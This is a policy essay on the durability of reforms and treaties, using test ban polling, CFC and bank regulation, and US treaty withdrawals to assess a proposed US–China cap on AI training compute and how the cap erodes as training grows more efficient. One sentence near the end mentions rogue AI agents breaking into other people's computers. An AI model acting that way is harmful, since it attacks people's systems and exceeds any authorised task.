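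Gallup and the Pew Research Center asked Americans about the Senate's test ban vote within two weeks. Gallup's results are in *Public Supports Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in Principle* (Moore, 1999), and Pew's are in *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood* (1999).

| Subject | Gallup, 21–24 October 1999 | Pew, 15–19 October 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 26 percent knew that the Senate had defeated the treaty | 49 percent had heard of the vote, 21 percent a lot |
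| Opinion | 59 percent wanted the Senate to ratify, 29 percent to defeat it | 47 percent disapproved of the rejection, 26 percent approved |
| Republicans | 50 percent for ratifying, 39 percent for defeat | 37 percent called the rejection good, 37 percent bad |

Senators who voted no had little to fear from these voters. Even Republicans leaned toward the treaty or were evenly split, and across the whole Gallup sample 39 percent felt strongly that the Senate should have ratified it, compared with 18 percent who felt strongly that it should not have. But only 8 percent had followed the arguments very closely. Arnold argues that legislators worry about results voters can notice and trace to a vote. Most voters did not notice, which explains why senators had little to fear. Some Democrats vowed to make the rejection an issue in the 2000 election, but George W. Bush, who attacked the treaty as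 a candidate, won the presidency.

The 59 percent support for ratifying the treaty was also soft, and it fell to 44 percent when Gallup offered a third choice of putting the treaty off. In the Pew poll, 35 percent of people who had heard something about the senators' reasons approved of the rejection, compared with 21 percent of those who had not. The opponents' arguments may have worked, or Republicans may simply have followed the debate more closely.

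The United States did not resume testing after the vote. Its moratorium, which no treaty required, proved more durable than the Senate's refusal would suggest and was still in place a quarter of a century after it began. It suited the people who had to keep it, because weapons scientists had learned to check old warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments and had less need to explode them.

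### What keeps a reform in place

Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) reports that more recent research finds repealing a law very different from passing one, though political scientists used to treat the two as similar. Laws often pass when activists and the press have focused attention on a new problem. Once a law is in force, people organise to protect what it gives them, and reversing it becomes difficult.

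The best-known study of whether reforms last is *Reforms at Risk*, by the political scientist Eric Patashnik. He followed six kinds of reform in American domestic policy, including taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and emissions trading, and concluded that reforms last when they break up the arrangement of agencies, politicians and interest groups that ran the policy, and so change who has power over it. Airline deregulation did this. The 1978 law led to the closure of the board that had set fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their networks to suit the new market. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes but left the same committees and lobbyists in place, and Congress soon began to add new loopholes.

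*How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) points out that Patashnik chose to study reforms that helped the general public but had no powerful groups behind them. An AI treaty would be in the same position. Its main beneficiaries would be people it spared from a disaster, and they would not know it had spared them.

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, shows how much organised beneficiaries help a policy last. Patashnik and Zelizer recount that President Johnson was confident older people would mobilise to defend their new benefits. The programme lasted and became a great political success but, like the test ban, it did not lead to further steps, such as the coverage for other groups that some of its sponsors had hoped for.

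*How long do policy changes matter*, an economist's summary of research, covers more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. Comparing the narrow wins with the narrow losses is close to an experiment, because chance largely decides whether such a vote passes. A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed.

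The economist found no sign that people came to favour a policy once they had it, or that policies built up their own support. The data best fitted the explanation that people stopped thinking about the subject, and few campaigners then tried to repeal what had passed or revive what had failed. Policies that drew more news coverage before the vote, or directly affected more people, lasted less well.

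These findings suggest that fading attention weakens the pressure to make a treaty but can protect one that already exists. It also protects a rejection, and the Senate has never voted again on the comprehensive test ban. State referendums are an imperfect guide to treaties, though, because opponents of a treaty need only persuade a president to withdraw, and the treaty also fails if the other country breaks it.

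AI might not get this protection, because new incidents would keep bringing the subject back to public attention, and well-funded companies would have a reason to keep attacking a cap whether or not voters remembered it. An AI treaty would probably need to rely more on organised defenders than the average state policy does.

### One reform that lasted and one that shrank

The literature suggests that a reform made after a crisis is more likely to last if it is set by statute or treaty instead of executive order, an agency runs it, some groups gain from keeping it, and the industry has already adapted. The rules on CFCs met all four conditions. Congress wrote the phase-out into the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the Environmental Protection Agency enforced it. Chemical companies invested in substitutes, which gave them good reason to want the old products banned.

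The CFC rules also kept getting stricter. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten existing limits without a new treaty, and requires a scientific review at least every four years. In 2022, 35 years after the original agreement, the Senate voted 69 to 27 for an amendment covering a newer group of chemicals, with 21 Republicans in favour.

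Financial regulation was less durable. After the 2008 crisis, Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which required closer supervision of every bank with at least $50 billion in assets. Banks paid for the extra supervision every year, and many lobbied against it. The people it protected, mostly taxpayers, had no lobby. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, with support from both parties. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed weaker standards, although supporters of the 2018 law argue that the old rules would not have saved the bank.

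Congress weakened the Dodd–Frank Act by raising a threshold, a change few voters would notice, though much of the act has survived. Any AI law that applies only above a threshold could be weakened the same way.

| Reform | Legal form | Body in charge | Who gains from keeping it | Industry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Treaty | Military monitoring agencies | Weapons laboratories, which kept their budgets | Moved underground | Lasted, full ban stalled |
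| CFC limits, 1987 | Treaty, then statute | Environmental Protection Agency | Makers of substitutes | Adapted quickly | Lasted and grew stricter |
| Bank supervision, 2010 | Statute | Federal Reserve | Taxpayers, not organised | Kept paying the costs | Narrowed in 2018 |
| AI reporting rule, 2023 | Executive order | Commerce Department | No organised group | Had little to adapt to | Revoked in 2025 |

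Four chosen cases cannot prove the theory, but they show it needs a small correction. The weapons laboratories accepted the test ban because it left them nearly everything they wanted. That made the treaty durable but also gave the laboratories a stake in continued testing. Winning over an industry with concessions may therefore conflict with moving on to stricter limits, unless the industry can profit from the next step, as the chemical companies could.

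### One president can leave a treaty

An international agreement is more vulnerable than a domestic law because a president may be able to end it without Congress. The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to make a treaty but "is silent as to how treaties may be terminated", according to a Congressional Research Service report quoted by Aftergood (2017). When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide the case. Presidents have since acted as if they can end treaties on their own.

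| Agreement | Form | American participation | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limiting missile defences | Treaty | 1972–2002 | George W. Bush gave six months' notice |
| INF Treaty, eliminating a class of missiles | Treaty | 1988–2019 | Trump gave six months' notice |
| Open Skies Treaty, allowing observation flights | Treaty | 2002–2020 | Trump gave six months' notice |
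| Iran nuclear deal | Unsigned political commitment | 2015–2018 | Trump reimposed sanctions |

The ABM and INF treaties contain withdrawal clauses much like the one that Harriman and Gromyko argued over in 1963, and each country decides for itself whether its supreme interests are at risk. A country can leave the Open Skies Treaty just by giving notice. In practice, a president acting alone can withdraw the United States from a treaty, even one that needed the votes of 67 senators.

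Congress tried to slow the US withdrawal from the Open Skies treaty by setting conditions in the defence law for 2020 that the Trump administration had to meet before leaving. The administration went ahead without meeting them, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies*. President Biden had criticised the withdrawal but did not rejoin the treaty, which would probably have required 67 Senate votes again.

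The Iran deal went faster, in less than three years, because nothing in American law held it in place. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath of US Withdrawal from the Iran Agreement* explains that Trump could have used the deal's own provisions to stop carrying out American commitments, but he simply reimposed sanctions in May 2018.

A president also needs a reason to leave a treaty, and an accusation of cheating is a good one. Common Dreams (2020) quotes Trump saying of Russia and the Open Skies Treaty, "until they adhere we will pull out". He had a stronger case for leaving the INF Treaty, because Russia had built a missile that the United States and its NATO allies believed the treaty banned. Inspections under that treaty had stopped in 2001, before the dispute over the missile began. An AI agreement with weak inspections would invite the same kind of dispute from its first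 year. China was not a party to the INF Treaty and had built many missiles of the kind it banned, which gave Washington another reason to leave. An AI deal between two countries could come under similar strain if a developer in a third country caught up.

### Do treaties last longer than executive agreements?

Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared how long treaties and executive agreements last, using 7,966 American agreements in force at some point between 1982 and 2012 and the methods medical researchers use to study survival. Treaties stayed in force significantly longer, even after he allowed for differences in subject, partner country and president. He thinks this is because getting a treaty through the Senate takes political effort, and a president who makes that effort shows other countries that the promise is serious.

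Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that he left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. In her own random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, more than half had an end date, and the executive agreements were more likely to have one than the treaties. An agreement that expires on schedule has not failed.

Koremenos adds that an agreement may last because it requires little. Some of the human rights treaties that the United States has joined have no end date and require it to change very little. Her criticism weakens Nyarko's result as evidence about commitment, but it doesn't show that treaties offer no stronger commitment. Presidents may also save treaties for promises they already expect to keep, which would make treaties last longer too.

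The Iran deal and the three arms treaties are probably a better guide to how long a cap on AI would last than thousands of agreements about farm exports and tax. The treaties lasted between 18 and 31 years, while the Iran deal, which was a political commitment, lasted less than three. Party support may explain part of that difference, because the treaties had both Republican and Democratic supporters when they began and the Iran deal had almost no Republican ones.

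### Which outcomes are easiest to abandon

A dialogue is the easiest arrangement to end, because nobody has to announce that it's over. The 2024 Geneva talks stopped when the US and China didn't arrange a second meeting. A joint statement has no exit procedure either, and a new president can ignore it without saying so. A president can usually leave an executive agreement under its own terms. A treaty normally takes the longest to leave because of its notice period, and leaving one attracts more criticism.

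An alert line has about as little legal force as a dialogue, but it may last longer than a treaty because hardly anyone gains from closing it. The hotline set up in 1963 still connects Washington and Moscow. An alert line would most likely fail through neglect, staying open while nobody answers, as has happened with Chinese officials. The presidents who left the ABM and INF treaties wanted weapons that those treaties banned. A cap on training runs would tempt every later president in the same way, so presidents would have the strongest motive to leave the agreement that is legally hardest to leave.

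A law passed to carry out a treaty gives some protection against a president who withdraws from it. If Congress had made it illegal for American companies to train models above a limit, that ban would remain law after the withdrawal unless Congress had made it depend on the treaty. A president who opposed the ban could still stop enforcing it, but companies would have to worry that the next president might start enforcing it again.

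### Pledges, orders and the 2028 election

By these standards, almost nothing Washington did about AI in 2026 would be hard to undo. The White House accord is voluntary, the incident channel is a political promise, and the understanding on military AI is unwritten. A company can leave the accord just by ceasing to follow it, and no agency is responsible for checking whether companies comply.

From January 2027 Democrats will control both houses of Congress while Trump remains president. This makes a new AI statute harder to pass, since he can veto it, and in 2026 he said that existing powers were enough. But divided government also makes any law that does pass harder to repeal, because the House, the Senate and the president would all have to agree, and a law passed in 2027 would have had supporters in both parties. Congress could use its committees to monitor the agreements it cannot vote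 on, by asking in public hearings whether officials had tested the incident channel. Chris Van Hollen, a senator who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the Senate Democratic leadership contest to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not said whether he wants such a committee, according to Lau and colleagues.

State laws are another safeguard. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011. Under Trahan's reported revision of the FRONTIER Act, federal law would override only state AI laws that are less strict. If a later Congress weakened the federal rules, the stricter state laws would remain unless Congress overrode them too. California's auditors could also become one of the organised groups that Patashnik argues a reform needs in order to last, because they would earn their living from the rules. State laws would not restrain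 China, but they would make it harder for American companies to return to how they operated before an agreement.

Trump leaves office on 20 January 2029, so even an agreement signed on the first day of 2027 would face a new president within about two years. The Iran deal was at a similar age when Trump left it. A deal made by Trump might be safer, because neither party's candidate could easily campaign against it. Republicans would find it awkward to denounce their own president's agreement, and many Democrats already want guardrails on AI.

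That protection fades as the president who made the deal loses influence. Nixon signed the ABM Treaty, Reagan the INF Treaty and George H. W. Bush the Open Skies Treaty, but Republican presidents withdrew from all three, 18 to 31 years after the treaties entered into force. AI changes so fast that even 18 years would be a great success for a treaty on it.

An AI agreement could also calm people, as the test ban did. If the two governments stopped rogue agents from breaking into other people's computers, the most visible harm would disappear, while companies would go on training more capable models where outsiders can't see. Supporters of stricter limits would lose their best argument. However, data centres are large, noisy and close to people's homes, so the industry can't move out of sight as completely as nuclear testing did in the 1960s. It is doubtful that annoyance about electricity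 bills can replace fear of superintelligence, but it would at least keep politicians interested in the industry.

### A computing limit goes out of date

The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, and those places have not changed. A limit on the calculations used in training would cover less every year, because the number needed for a given ability falls by two thirds annually, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If L is the legal limit and t the number of years since governments set it, a run at the limit is then worth

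E(t) = L × 3<sup>t</sup>

calculations at the efficiency of the starting year. The table applies this to the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in their draft treaty.

| Years after the limit is set | What a run at the limit is worth in first-year terms | Limit needed to allow only the original ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 1 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
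| 2 | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

After about four years and two months, a developer could reach the ability that the treaty meant to ban with a run below 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, which is too small to need approval under the draft. If nobody had updated the limit, the treaty would fail to prevent this even while it was in force and both governments were obeying it. The trend may slow down, especially if governments also restrict research into better methods, as the draft proposes.

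Somebody therefore has to be able to lower the limit. The yearly adjustment in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill would be quick, but a secretary from an administration keen on the race could raise the limit just as quickly. Under the draft treaty, either Washington or Beijing could probably use the council's veto to block a cut, and the old limit would then stay in place and weaken over time. Negotiators could instead write the annual cut into the treaty, so that the limit fell by two thirds each year unless both sides agreed to stop. The Montreal Protocol's first cuts also followed a fixed schedule. If progress slowed, though, the limit would become much stricter than anyone had intended, and companies would have a strong case for leaving.

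Koremenos's research suggests a fixed term instead. She argues that agreements with an end date work best when the future is hard to predict, because neither side fears being stuck with bad terms. In the 1962 coffee agreement, Latin American exporters wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while African exporters expected to grow. Both groups accepted quotas because the deal was temporary, and revised them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. The United States and China are in a similar position on AI, with one ahead and the other expecting to catch up.

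Every renewal gives opponents another chance to block a treaty, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes that the first Trump administration did not support extending New START, the treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, for the full five years it allowed. Biden agreed to the full extension in early 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. A four-year AI treaty that began in 2027 would come up for renewal in 2031. If the new text had to go back to the Senate after a year or two without a serious incident, the vote could attract as little notice as the one in 1999.
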